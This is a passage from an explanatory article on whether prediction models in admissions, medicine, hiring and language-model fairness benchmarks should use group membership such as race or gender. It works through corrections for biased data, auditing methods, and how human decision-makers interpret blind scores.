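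Kleinberg and colleagues tested this with a simulation. Inside Higher Ed (2023) describes the data, which came from the National Education Longitudinal Study of 1988 and included students' race, school grades and test scores. The models tried to select students who would get good grades in college. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, which shares three authors with the 2018 work, compares the admitted classes when 14% of the students in each go on to earn low grades:

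| Model | Black students' share of those admitted |
|---|---|
| Race-blind | 7% |
| Inputs adjusted for race beforehand | 11% |
| Race-aware | 19% |

So the college could admit far more Black students without admitting a larger share who would struggle. The researchers attribute the blind model's errors to differences between groups in how test scores and other predictors relate to college grades.

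These results use college grades as the true outcome. If professors graded Black students too harshly, the 14% would include some whose work was better than their grades show. Colleges may also be unable to act on the results, since the US Supreme Court ruled in 2023 against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

Group totals also give little information about individual applicants. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) compared the change in an applicant's rank from removing race from the data with the change from retraining the same model on resampled data. Removing race made outcomes more arbitrary for most applicants, but outcomes were highly arbitrary under every policy, with at most 9% of applicants consistently ranked in the top 20%.

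### Incomplete medical records

A feature can also be less complete for one group. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied a model that predicts colorectal cancer. One of its main inputs is the patient's self-reported family history of the disease, and the quality of this information varied by race. Adding race to the model improved its predictions and raised the proportion of Black participants among those it classed as high-risk.

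A hypothetical example shows why knowing race can help a model predict risk. Suppose 20% of both Black and white patients have a relative who had the cancer. These patients have a 4% risk, and everyone else has a 1% risk. The records are complete for white patients but miss half of the Black patients' family histories. Of 100 Black patients, 90 have no family history on file, but 10 of those 90 do have one. The average risk for the 90 is (10 × 4% + 80 × 1%)/90, or about 1.3%, whereas white patients with the same blank entry have a 1% risk.

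The blind model gives everyone with a blank entry a risk between those two figures. The aware model gets both averages right, but it cannot identify which 10 of the 90 Black patients have the affected relative. Asking patients more carefully about their families would help those 10 much more than including race does, and in this example race would then not improve the predictions.

The US health algorithm that Obermeyer studied earlier had a flawed target, so a better target helped. A better target does not correct a flawed feature, as the test example shows.

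Using race can also do harm. For years, doctors estimated kidney function with a formula that raised the result for Black patients by about 16%, on the conjecture that they had more muscle. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, this made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were and delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. A model that uses group membership is better than a blind one only if the difference it applies between groups matches the difference in the true outcome. Some medical institutions have removed race from their algorithms. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* reports that such decisions also reflect a worry that using race as a predictor can make a social category look like a biological one.

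### Diabetes screening

Body mass index (BMI), which relates weight to height, is a standard predictor of type 2 diabetes, but the risk at a given BMI differs between groups. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues measured what happens when a model can't account for this difference. They used data on 18,000 people aged 18 to 70 from a US health survey, covering 2011 to 2018, that combines interviews with laboratory tests. One model estimated risk from age and BMI, and another also used race and ethnicity. Earlier research suggested that screening is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 1.5%.

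The blind model underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. It would estimate a risk of about 1.15% for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5, and so would not recommend screening, although the actual rate among such patients is close to 2%. It would estimate 1.9% for a 40-year-old white patient with a BMI of 20.5 and recommend screening, although the actual rate is 1.3%. Both groups are worse off than under the aware model. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have one whose expected costs exceed its benefits.

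These shares make the harm look larger than it probably is. Most patients get the same recommendation from both models, and those who don't are mostly near the threshold, where the decision matters least. If screening is just worthwhile at a risk of 1.5%, its cost equals 1.5% of the benefit of finding a case. At a risk of 2%, the expected benefit is about 1.33 times the cost, so the Asian patient in the example, who misses screening, loses a net benefit equal to a third of its cost. The white patient loses about 13% of that cost. If these two patients are typical of those affected, the average loss is about 5% of the cost of one screening per Asian patient and about 1% per white patient.

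By contrast, a patient with a 10% risk would lose more than five times the cost of screening by not being screened, but a blind model is unlikely to make an error large enough to put that patient below the threshold. A clinic with other reasons to avoid using race may accept losses of this size. The argument is weaker where a blind model's errors are large compared with the distance to the threshold, or where people care about who gets selected as well as the total benefit. In the admissions simulation, for example, the choice of model changed Black students' share of the class from 7% to 19%.

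### Signals that point in opposite directions

In the diabetes example, a higher BMI means a higher risk in every group, and only the amount differs. Dwork and colleagues' example of students who choose science or finance is more extreme, because the same choice is a good sign in one group and a bad sign in the other.

Suppose again that ability is either 60 or 70. In group 0, the stronger students choose finance and the weaker ones choose science. In group 1, it is the other way round. Half of each group studies each subject.

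If the groups are equally large, the average ability in both subjects is 65, so the blind model predicts 65 for everyone. An employer that hires only people with a predicted ability of at least 68 would hire nobody from either group using the blind model. With the aware model, it would hire the stronger half of each group.

If group 1 is a fifth of the students, the blind model predicts 68 for finance and 62 for science. The employer then hires every finance student, who are the stronger half of group 0 and the weaker half of group 1. Because the employer hires the same share of each group, comparing selection rates does not reveal the problem.

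Checking for proxies would not reveal a problem either, since a student's choice of subject gives no information about their group. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, repeat the original example as an objection to blindness. Also dropping the features most closely correlated with the group, which they call suppression, would leave this model unchanged.

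It is unclear how often real signals reverse like this. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) describes the harm from blindness as well known in theory and practice. Its main practical example is "ban the box", a policy that stops employers from seeing applicants' criminal records and that reduced minority applicants' chances of getting a job. But that policy hides a feature rather than group membership, so it is poor evidence about the effect of hiding race.

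### Language models that treat every group alike

A language model can have information about the group and still fail to use it. Many questions name the groups directly, and the correct answer to some of them depends on the group. For example, the US military draft has applied only to men, and a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jewish candidates.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* and found that 32 rewarded treating all groups alike. They then built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of each set, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same.

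Four of the eight question sets are factual, covering religion by country, the make-up of occupations, US discrimination law and grounds for asylum. The other four depend on values. Their questions are about which of two assumptions or phrases is more harmful, whether an occupation should try to recruit more of some group, and who should avoid wearing, for example, a war bonnet to a costume party.

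Let A be the number of correct distinctions in the first 1,000 questions, and W the number of times the model wrongly distinguishes between groups in the other 1,000. The two scores are

difference awareness = A/1,000

contextual awareness = A/(A + W).

The first score is low when a model fails to account for real group differences, and the second is low when it also treats groups as different where they aren't. Random guessing gives about one third on both.

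The researchers tested ten models in late 2024, from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored nearly perfectly on two older fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. Models with more general knowledge had better contextual awareness, but no better difference awareness.

They also tried four instructions meant to reduce bias on three of the larger models. One told the model that the law forbids considering any protected characteristic. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, especially on the questions about values. Some factual answers changed too. When told to be fair, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to group differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

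A wrong answer about the law is an error, but a low score on whether employers should make special efforts to recruit Black managers may only mean that the model's answers reflect different values from the researchers'. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against averaging the eight scores.

### Results on newer models

For *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026), Tang, Truong and colleagues gave 250 questions from each set to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. They asked the questions in 22 formats that should not affect the answers, such as numbering the options instead of lettering them. The table gives the lowest and highest difference awareness across those formats.

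| Questions about | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Religion by country | 20–30% | 24–29% |
| Make-up of occupations | 85–90% | 62–87% |
| US discrimination law | 75–79% | 81–86% |
| Grounds for asylum | 46–68% | 60–74% |
| Harmful assumptions | 14–40% | 51–64% |
| Offensive phrases | 26–55% | 34–58% |
| Recruitment efforts | 70–88% | 76–97% |
| Cultural appropriation | 47–61% | 68–85% |

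Changing only the format can shift a score by more than 20 points. Across all 13 models, format typically explained about 90% of the variation in difference awareness, so small differences between models mean little.

The low scores also have different causes. On religion, the cause looks like a lack of knowledge. Both models also had low contextual awareness there, because they often named one country as more Christian when the two were about equal. On harmful assumptions, GPT-5.5's low score is closer to blindness, since the model tends to treat the groups alike even where the test calls for a distinction. When it did draw a distinction, it was nearly always right to, with a contextual awareness of at least 96%.

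In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with debiasing instructions on ten models, using the four sets about values. The table shows difference awareness for the three largest models before and after the researchers asked them to reconsider.

| Questions about | GPT-5.6-Luna | Kimi-K2.6 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17% → 1% | 42% → 21% | 38% → 41% |
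| Offensive phrases | 27% → 12% | 50% → 33% | 13% → 49% |
| Recruitment efforts | 77% → 25% | 29% → 27% | 12% → 7% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% → 12% | 63% → 37% | 56% → 39% |

The instructions still make most scores worse, but GLM-5.1 improved on two sets. The second figure in each cell is an average over three follow-up prompts, one of which only repeated the question, so the wording about bias may not explain the whole change. The models also had to answer with a single letter and no explanation, so the scores may understate what they can do when they reason first.

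Zhang and colleagues suspect that models can recognise group differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule. They split the task in two, asking the model first whether group membership matters in the situation and then for its answer. This prompt produced higher difference awareness than four other ways of prompting in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

Some of that gain came from treating groups differently even when the question called for equal treatment. GPT-5.6-Luna answered that group membership mattered in 97% of the recruitment questions, when it mattered in half. Its difference awareness on these questions rose from 77% to 90%, but its accuracy on the questions that called for equal treatment fell from 44% to 14%. Its overall accuracy improved on two of the four sets and fell on the other two.

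Training may work better than prompting. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on a larger model's answers to such questions and raised its accuracy from 39.0% to 68.8%. They found that raising accuracy could make the model's explanations more harmful, so they added a step that finds the harmful explanations and retrains the model on better ones.

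## Learning the difference openly and correcting it afterwards

A firm that suspects its managers of underrating women can include gender in the model's inputs instead of hiding it. The points managers take off women's scores then show up as an effect of being a woman, which the firm can remove.

In the version of the example where support experience is useful, employees without it have a true performance of 70 and those with it have 74, but managers still take 10 points off every woman's rating.

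| Employee | Share of staff | True performance | Aware model | Blind model | Everyone scored as a man | Average of both genders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with support experience | 40% | 74 | 64 | 66 | 74 | 69 |
| Woman without it | 10% | 70 | 60 | 68 | 70 | 65 |
| Man with support experience | 10% | 74 | 74 | 66 | 74 | 69 |
| Man without it | 40% | 70 | 70 | 68 | 70 | 65 |

The blind model penalises support experience, so a firm that promoted the half of its staff the model scored highest would promote exactly the wrong half. The aware model's only error is the ten-point gap between the groups.

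### A separate cut-off for each group

The simplest correction leaves the aware model alone and changes the decision:

1. Train the model on the ratings, with gender as an input.
2. Estimate how many points the managers take off women's ratings, here 10.
3. Choose the true performance that a promotion requires, say 72, and lower the cut-off for women by the estimate, to 62.

The firm then promotes everyone with support experience and nobody else, which is correct.

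The firm might also want to promote more women than accurate ratings alone would lead it to. Rambachan and colleagues prove in general what Kleinberg and colleagues argued for college admissions, that this wish should not change how the firm trains the model. They imagine a planner who can select a fixed share of applicants and wants to maximise

Σ ψ(g) · θ(g, x) · t(g, x) · P(g, x),

where the sum runs over every combination of group g and features x. P is the share of applicants with that combination, t is their chance of selection, and θ is the proportion of them who would turn out well. The weight ψ is how much the planner values a good outcome for a member of the group. The best rule is to select people whose estimated θ exceeds a cut-off for their group. For example, if the planner gives women a weight of 1.2 and men a weight of 1, and the cut-off for men is a 60% chance of success,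 the cut-off for women is 50%. The weights affect only the cut-offs, a result that Rambachan and colleagues call equity irrelevance.

The result holds even if the recorded target is biased. The planner starts with beliefs about how ratings relate to performance. With enough data, she can train a model to predict the biased ratings accurately, then use those beliefs to convert its predictions into performance estimates. She would ignore the ratings only if she thought they contained no information about performance. Even ratings that tended to be higher for worse employees would be useful, because she could reverse them.

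This is consistent with the theorem of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, under which leaving out the group can make predictions of the true outcome more accurate, because their theorem is about scores that people use uncorrected. Hiding gender can help a firm that will not correct the scores, but it can't help a planner who intends to, since she can always recover the blind scores by averaging the aware scores of men and women with the same file.

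The result assumes that the planner both builds the model and makes the decisions, and that she can set different cut-offs for different groups, which the law often forbids. It also assumes that she cares only about whom she selects and how they turn out, so the formula leaves out the objection that using race at all is wrong, whatever the outcome.

The training records must also be a random sample of the people the planner will judge. The researchers' hiring example may not meet this requirement, since only people the employer hired have performance reviews.

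The planner also needs beliefs about the bias for every combination of group and features. With 20 yes/no features, there are over a million combinations for each group. One adjusted cut-off per group is enough only if the bias leaves the order within each group intact, as a flat ten-point deduction does. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020), a short companion paper, adds that many decisions have no precisely defined outcome to predict. Its example is the US health algorithm, whose designers used spending as the outcome because illness has no single obvious measure.

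### Giving everyone the same group

Another approach changes the scores instead of the cut-offs. Ghili and colleagues call their version "train-then-mask":

1. Train the model on all the features, including gender.
2. Score every employee as if they had the same gender.
3. Add whatever constant makes the resulting decisions most accurate on records held back from training.

In the firm, scoring everyone as a man recovers true performance exactly. Scoring everyone as a woman keeps the same order but makes every score ten points lower. The last step sets the wrong level because the held-back records are also biased. The constant that minimizes squared error against the ratings subtracts 5 points from the scores that treat everyone as a man, giving 65 and 69.

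Averaging gives those scores directly. The firm scores each employee once as a man and once as a woman, and averages the two scores using the proportions of men and women on its staff. If f(x, a) is the aware model's score, the averaged score and the blind score are

averaged: Σ f(x, a) · P(a)

blind: Σ f(x, a) · P(a | x),

with the sums running over the two genders. The blind model weights the genders by their shares among people with that particular file, which creates the false penalty for support experience. Averaging uses the same shares for every file, so everyone loses 5 points and the penalty disappears.

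A man and a woman with the same file get the same score under either method. The firm needs to know people's gender in the training data, but not when it scores them. It also doesn't need to estimate the bias, because both methods remove the whole effect of gender, whatever its size. That makes them easy to use, but the firm has to treat the whole effect as bias.

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) presents a method of this kind for setting prices or deciding eligibility. Pope and Sydnor were concerned with variables such as postcodes and credit scores, which are correlated with characteristics that the law prohibits using. They report that the method eliminates proxy effects and predicts better than a model that excludes those variables entirely.

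Ghili and colleagues compared masking with hiding the group on three public datasets. The protected characteristic was sex in the income data, age in the credit data and race in the reoffending data. The gap is the difference between the two groups in the proportion of people a linear model put in the positive class.

| Dataset | Accuracy, group hidden | Accuracy, masked | Gap, group hidden | Gap, masked |
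|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 82.4% | 82.3% | 16.3 points | 9.2 points |
| German credit | 73% | 74% | 23 points | 19 points |
| Compas (reoffending) | 76.5% | 76.6% | 22 points | 20 points |

Masking narrowed the gap in every dataset with almost no loss of accuracy, though the change was large only in the income data. Accuracy was measured against the recorded target, so the table doesn't show whether masking brought decisions closer to the truth.

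The researchers also counted how often each model reversed the aware model's order for two people in the same group. The masked linear model never did, because giving everyone the same gender in a linear model shifts all the scores in a group by the same amount. Neural networks can combine gender with other features in more complicated ways, so masking can change the order within a group. On the credit data, the masked network reversed 26% of pairs, compared with 33% for the network trained without group membership.

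### What masking leaves behind

Masking removes only the part of the bias that the model attributes to the group. Suppose the file includes last year's rating, and managers took 10 points off women's ratings that year too. If performance hasn't changed, last year's rating predicts this year's perfectly. The model gives it all the weight and gives gender none, so even when everyone is scored as a man, women still score 10 points lower than men who perform equally well.

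The choice of which gender to score everyone as also matters if the bias is uneven. Suppose managers take 10 points off only those women who have worked in support. Men's ratings are still 70 without the experience and 74 with it, but women's are now 70 and 64. Scoring everyone as a man gives the right answer, but scoring everyone as a woman makes support experience look harmful, and so does averaging the two scores, which gives 70 and 69. To choose correctly, the firm would have to know that its managers rate men accurately. Ghili and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the model ranks any two files in the same order whichever group it scores them as.

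Masking can do more harm than hiding the group from the model. In the earlier example, a test scores one group ten points too low, and a model trained on true ability learns to add the ten points back. Scoring everyone as a member of the other group removes this correction, so the false gap returns to ten points, compared with five for the blind model.

Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes*, trained models of pregnancy complications on records from 20 hospitals in the north-western US. Each model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so a hospital can see what the model has learned about race. The researchers suggested setting that contribution to zero before using the model if it reflects bias, but they did not test this. In their data, American Indian and Alaska Native patients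 had a higher risk of severe complications than white patients after allowing for the other features. If that difference is real, setting the contribution to zero would make the model underestimate these patients' risk.

### Using the group only during training

A developer can also train a model that never receives the group as an input but uses group data to restrict what it learns:

1. Give the model the features alone.
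2. During training, add a penalty that grows with the gap between the groups' average scores.
3. Use the finished model without any group data.

In the firm, women's average score minus men's is 0.6 times the difference between the scores for people with and without support experience, so the averages are equal only if everyone gets the same score, 67. This removes the false penalty but makes the model useless for choosing whom to promote. Equal averages are also the wrong aim here because women are more likely to have the useful experience, which makes their true performance 2.4 points higher than men's on average.

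With more features, the model can also close the gap by using ones that are irrelevant to the decision. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, simulated an employer that had hired people purely on years of experience. Men averaged 11 years and women 5, so the employer had hired far more men. The data also included hair length, which had played no part in hiring. A model trained with a constraint of this kind made the hiring rates nearly equal by favouring long hair. It rejected some short-haired women with over 12 years of experience, whom the employer would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with much less. Accuracy fell from 96% to 74%.

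The researchers found a milder version of the problem in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at almost the same rate, so they created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. Gender was hard to predict from the remaining data (AUC 0.59). The constraint turned 43 predicted admissions into rejections, and five of those applicants were women whose files resembled men's.

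Separate cut-offs for women and men narrowed the gap in admission rates more than constraining the model did. Without a constraint, the model's admission rate for women was 71.4% of its rate for men. The constrained model could raise this to 77.6% at most. Separate cut-offs raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy.

Lipton and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Of all rules that select given proportions of each group, the most accurate one ranks the people in each group by the aware model's predictions and selects from the top. Any other rule selects someone with a lower predicted chance over someone in the same group with a higher one. Accuracy here is measured against the recorded target, but if the bias doesn't change the order within each group, the same people are also the best choice by true outcomes.

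They also point out that if the features reveal the group completely, a powerful enough constrained model can treat the groups differently in any way that a model given the group as an input could. In 2022, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues reported in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* that neural networks did something close to this. They trained networks to recognise attributes of faces in photographs, such as smiling, with a penalty for selecting the groups at different rates. Then they tested how well a simple classifier could predict the protected characteristic from each network's last layer.

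A stronger penalty was associated with better recognition of the group in 71 of 72 combinations of task and characteristic, and the relationship was statistically significant in 62. For a network that judged whether faces were attractive, the classifier's accuracy at recognizing gender rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%. The researchers also closely reproduced the constrained network's decisions by adding a gender score to an ordinary network's output. When they changed that score to the other gender's typical value, up to 30% of the decisions changed, compared with about 7% when the same network was retrained from a different random start.

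Photographs show gender clearly, so networks that read personnel files may do this less. Lohaus and colleagues say that their findings apply to some methods on some datasets, and they don't expect the same from adversarial training and similar methods. But a developer who uses a penalty for unequal selection can't assume that the finished network ignores the group just because the group isn't an input.

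### Why the training data need the group

Suppose that in one firm, support work really makes people 2 points worse and the managers rate fairly. In another, it really makes people 4 points better, but the managers take 10 points off women's ratings. If both firms delete gender from their records, each could show an average rating of 68 for people without support experience and 66 for people with it. If they keep gender, the firms are easy to tell apart, because men with support experience get lower ratings than other men in the fair firm and higher ratings in the unfair one.

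In *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, Zhu (2024) proves a theorem about this kind of ambiguity. In the model, people decide whether becoming qualified is worth the effort, and a decision maker accepts those who seem likely enough to be qualified. The groups start out identical, but if one faces a tougher standard, fewer of its members find it worthwhile to qualify, and their lower qualification rate then seems to justify the standard.

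Zhu calls a decision maker's rule "ideal" if it helps the disadvantaged group whenever the standards are unequal and if the situations that persist under it are exactly the fair ones. Requiring equal acceptance rates is not ideal, because it can lead to a lasting state in which one group faces lower standards and so has less reason to qualify. Some rules are ideal if the model's predictions use group data, but Zhu proves that none can be if the training data omit group membership.

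The proof uses a fair and an unfair situation that look the same without group data. In Zhu's illustration, applicants have a grade and a reference letter that describes them as "wonderful" or "bad". In the fair situation, the letters report real qualities that grades don't capture. In the unfair one, the referee writes "wonderful" for one group and "bad" for the other, and the favoured group is better qualified only because its members know they will be accepted. In both situations, the data without group membership show that people with good letters are more often qualified, by the same amount. A rule based only on these data must allow the decision maker to use the letters in both situations or in neither, so it is wrong in one of them.

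Group data reveal the difference, because in the second world the letter predicts nothing among members of the same group. Zhu concludes that removing group membership from the training data prevents the model's predictions from fully revealing the discrimination in the data. Under the proposed remedy, "common identity", the decision maker trains the model with group membership included, gives everyone with the same features the same weighted average of the group predictions, and applies one cut-off. In the second world, the letter then has no effect on anyone's score. The remedy still works if the model misjudges how qualified each group is, as long as the error disappears once the groups are equally qualified.

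The theorem relies on the strong assumption that each feature depends either only on whether the person is qualified or, given the other features, only on the group. A test that underestimates one group's ability fits neither description. Zhu suggests that regulators could make firms remove such features, but this would also discard the test's information about ability.

### How large the correction should be

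Group data show how large the difference in ratings is, but not how much of it is bias. Even the planner in Rambachan and colleagues' paper has to rely on her prior beliefs to judge how much is bias.

If the firm misjudges how much managers underrate women, its correction creates a new error. Suppose the firm lowers women's cut-off from 70 to 60 because their ratings are 10 points lower than those of men with the same file. If managers take off only 6 points and the other 4 are a real difference in performance, a woman rated 60 has a true performance of 66, so the firm promotes women at 66 and men at 70. If managers take off 14 points and women really perform 4 points better than those men, a woman needs a true performance of 74.

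The table compares the possible corrections with the blind model when the gap in ratings is ten points. It shows the mean squared error against true performance.

| How much of the gap is bias | No correction | Add 5 points to women's scores | Add 10 points | Blind model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 points | 50 | 12.5 | 0 | 34 |
| 5 points | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| None | 0 | 12.5 | 50 | 16 |

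Masking treats everyone as a man, which gives the same scores as adding 10 points, so it is the best choice if the whole gap is bias and the worst if none of it is. Adding 5 points is more accurate than hiding gender in all three rows, and in this firm the same holds for any other split of the ten points between bias and real difference. A firm free to adjust scores by gender could therefore do better than a blind model by guessing that half the gap is bias. But if the files revealed gender almost completely, the blind model would behave like the uncorrected aware one, which is more accurate than adding 5 points when more than three-quarters of the gap is real.

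A small sample of outside assessments would improve on the guess. Suppose assessors judge the work of 200 men and 200 women, and the difference between an employee's rating and assessment has a standard deviation of 12 points within each gender. The firm could then estimate a uniform bias to within about 2.4 points, with 95% confidence. It would need many more assessments if the bias varied between kinds of employees.

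### Auditing without knowing who is in each group

A firm that chooses a blind model still needs group data to compare men's and women's scores. Companies and government agencies rarely have complete records of people's race, according to Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023) in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*. The usual substitute in the US is to use someone's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to a racial group. An auditor can then take a weighted average of the scores for each group, counting someone with an 80% chance of being a member as 0.8 of a member. Alternatively, the auditor can fit a straight line to the scores against the probabilities and read off the difference between the line's values at 0% and 100%.

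In the original worked example, where support experience has no value, an auditor who knew only who had worked in support would give each of them an 80% chance of being a woman, and everyone else 20%. The two methods would give the following gaps between men and women:

| What the auditor checks | True gap | Weighted average | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' ratings | 10 | 3.6 | 10 |
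| Blind model's scores | 3.6 | 3.6 | 10 |

The estimates are the same in both rows because the ratings and the blind scores both average 8 points below true performance for people with support experience and 2 points below for everyone else. The auditor therefore can't tell that hiding gender has removed most of the gap.

Elzayn and colleagues derive the size of each error. Let S be the score, B actual membership (1 or 0) and q the estimated probability of membership. Then

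weighted average = true gap − E[Cov(S, B | q)] / Var(B)

straight line = true gap + E[Cov(S, q | B)] / Var(q),

where the gap is the average score of members minus that of non-members. The weighted average is wrong when scores differ between members and non-members with the same estimated probability. This happens with the managers' ratings, because the managers know who is a woman and the auditor doesn't. The straight line is wrong when scores vary with the estimated probability among people in the same group, as the blind model's scores do.

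If both covariances have the same sign, the true gap lies between the two estimates. An auditor can check the signs with a small sample of people whose group is known, perhaps from a voluntary survey. On voter registration data, bounding the gap this way gave ranges up to 5.5 times narrower than earlier methods. In the firm, the range would still run from 3.6 to 10, so an auditor who wanted a narrower range would have to ask more people their gender.

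In the *Iowa Law Review*, Prince and Schwarcz suggest that the law require firms to collect and disclose data on which protected groups people belong to, and to use models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables.

Rambachan and colleagues consider what a regulator should do when some firms want to discriminate. If the regulator can control only which characteristics firms use, banning the use of group membership can help, but a firm that wants to exclude one group may then screen on irrelevant features that are more common in that group. If firms must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can let them use any characteristic that predicts the outcome and still stop them from discriminating. This part of the analysis assumes that people with the same relevant features perform equally well whatever their group, so group membership is not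 one of those characteristics. The analysis also does not cover a regulator who is unsure how much of a difference between groups is bias.

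## What people do with a blind score

At many organisations, a person makes the decision and uses the score only as advice. The firm might have a promotion committee whose members read the file and look at the model's score. They would still know whether the employee is a man or a woman, even if gender is hidden from the model. They may mark women down themselves, or they may have been making allowances for women, which is harder to do with a blind score.

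### How a committee reads a blind score

*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) models a decision maker who starts with beliefs about each group and revises them after seeing a score. In the model, the score is the average true outcome of past people with the same features. The blind score averages over both groups together, while the aware score averages over each group separately.

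Suppose men and women with the same file both perform at 70 on average, but the committee expects 70 from the men and 60 from the women. The firm has so many accurate records that the committee trusts any average it receives. The committee learns from the blind score that people with this file average 70. It expected 65, so it raises both estimates by 5 points, to 75 for men and 65 for women. The ten-point gap remains, and both estimates are now wrong. If the committee received the aware scores instead, it would learn that women with this file average 70 and would correct only its estimate for women.

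With fewer records, the committee gives some weight to the score and some to its earlier belief. Let δ be the gap it expects, Δ the true gap, and n the number of past employees with this file, half of them women. Individual performance has a variance of σ², and τ² measures how unsure the committee is about each group's average. On average, the gap in its final estimates is

with the blind score: δ

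with the aware score: (σ²δ + (n/2)τ²Δ) / (σ² + (n/2)τ²).

If σ is 12 and τ is 4, records of nine men and nine women reduce the committee's 10-point gap to 5 points, and records of 81 of each reduce it to 1 point. With the blind score, the gap stays at 10 points no matter how many records the firm has.

Gillis and colleagues prove a more general version for large samples. They measure disparity by the difference between decisions about people who have the same features but belong to different groups, and accuracy by expected squared error against the true outcome. If the true gap is positive but the decision maker expects a larger one, hiding the group from the algorithm makes the final decisions more unequal and less accurate. If the organisation applied the scores automatically, hiding the group would remove the disparity but make the decisions somewhat less accurate.

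The result depends on how people interpret a surprising average. A committee that was certain about men but unsure about women would attribute the whole surprise to women and raise its estimate for them from 60 to 70, even with a blind score. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the committee would still expect the gap after learning the pooled average. It also excludes beliefs that no data could change.

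### Whose bias reaches the decision

Gillis and colleagues also assume that the training data are accurate, though they acknowledge that hiding the group may correct for biased data, which is why the firm considered it. One example can cover both cases if we let either the managers or the committee be biased. In the table, men and women with the same file perform equally well, and the committee trusts the scores completely.

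| Managers' ratings | Gap the committee expects | Final gap, aware score | Final gap, blind score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten points too low for women | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Accurate | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ten points too low for women | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The final gap comes from the ratings if the score is aware, and from the committee if the score is blind. Hiding gender therefore makes sense if the firm trusts its committee more than the managers who wrote the ratings. If the same managers sit on the committee, the firm is probably in the last row, where hiding gender achieves nothing.

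These are gaps between people with identical files, so they leave out any bias that returns through proxies.

### Guessing other people's mathematics scores

Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment, whose results they call preliminary in the 2023 version of their paper. They recruited 1,241 people online to guess how well others had done on six math questions, and rewarded accurate guesses. The test-takers were 207 men and 189 women from an earlier study.

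Each participant judged up to 12 test-takers and always saw their age, gender and education. Participants also received help from an "algorithmic assistant", which gave the average score of a set of other test-takers. Depending on the participant, this set was everyone, people in the same age range, or people with the same age range and education. The researchers randomly decided whether the average pooled men and women, which made the assistant blind to gender, or covered only the test-taker's own gender.

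The main measure was the average guess for women minus the average guess for men, weighted to match the mix of ages and education among the test-takers. Women had done better on the test. With a blind assistant, participants guessed that men had done better, although weighting for age and education reduced this error. With an aware assistant, the difference was indistinguishable from zero, which was closer to the truth but still did not reflect women's higher scores.

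A second comparison complicates this result. Fewer of the women had a four-year degree, so the researchers also compared men and women with the same mix of ages and education. Participants with a blind assistant rated these men and women about equally. Those with an aware assistant rated women higher, which made the gap wider but closer to the real one.

The theory concerns people with identical profiles, and participants showed no sign of rating women below men with the same profile. Gillis and colleagues think the overall gap arose because participants misunderstood how education relates to mathematics scores for each gender. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people use group averages to correct mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that a blind score leaves a prejudice against women in place. The results are also averages for each gender, and an average can improve even if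 guesses about individuals don't.

The "ban the box" policy hides applicants' criminal records from employers, but not their race. Researchers tested how race and criminal history affected real employers' hiring decisions in New Jersey and New York City before and after the policy took effect. *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, reports that the results supported the concern that the policy encourages racial discrimination. This fits the idea that employers who know less about an individual rely more on what they believe about the group.

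### Anonymous résumés in France

An organisation can also hide group membership from the people who make the decisions. In 2006, France passed a law requiring firms with more than 50 employees to recruit from anonymous résumés, but the government never issued the regulations needed to enforce it. The public employment service first tried a voluntary scheme. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, by Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, reports a randomised trial of that scheme.

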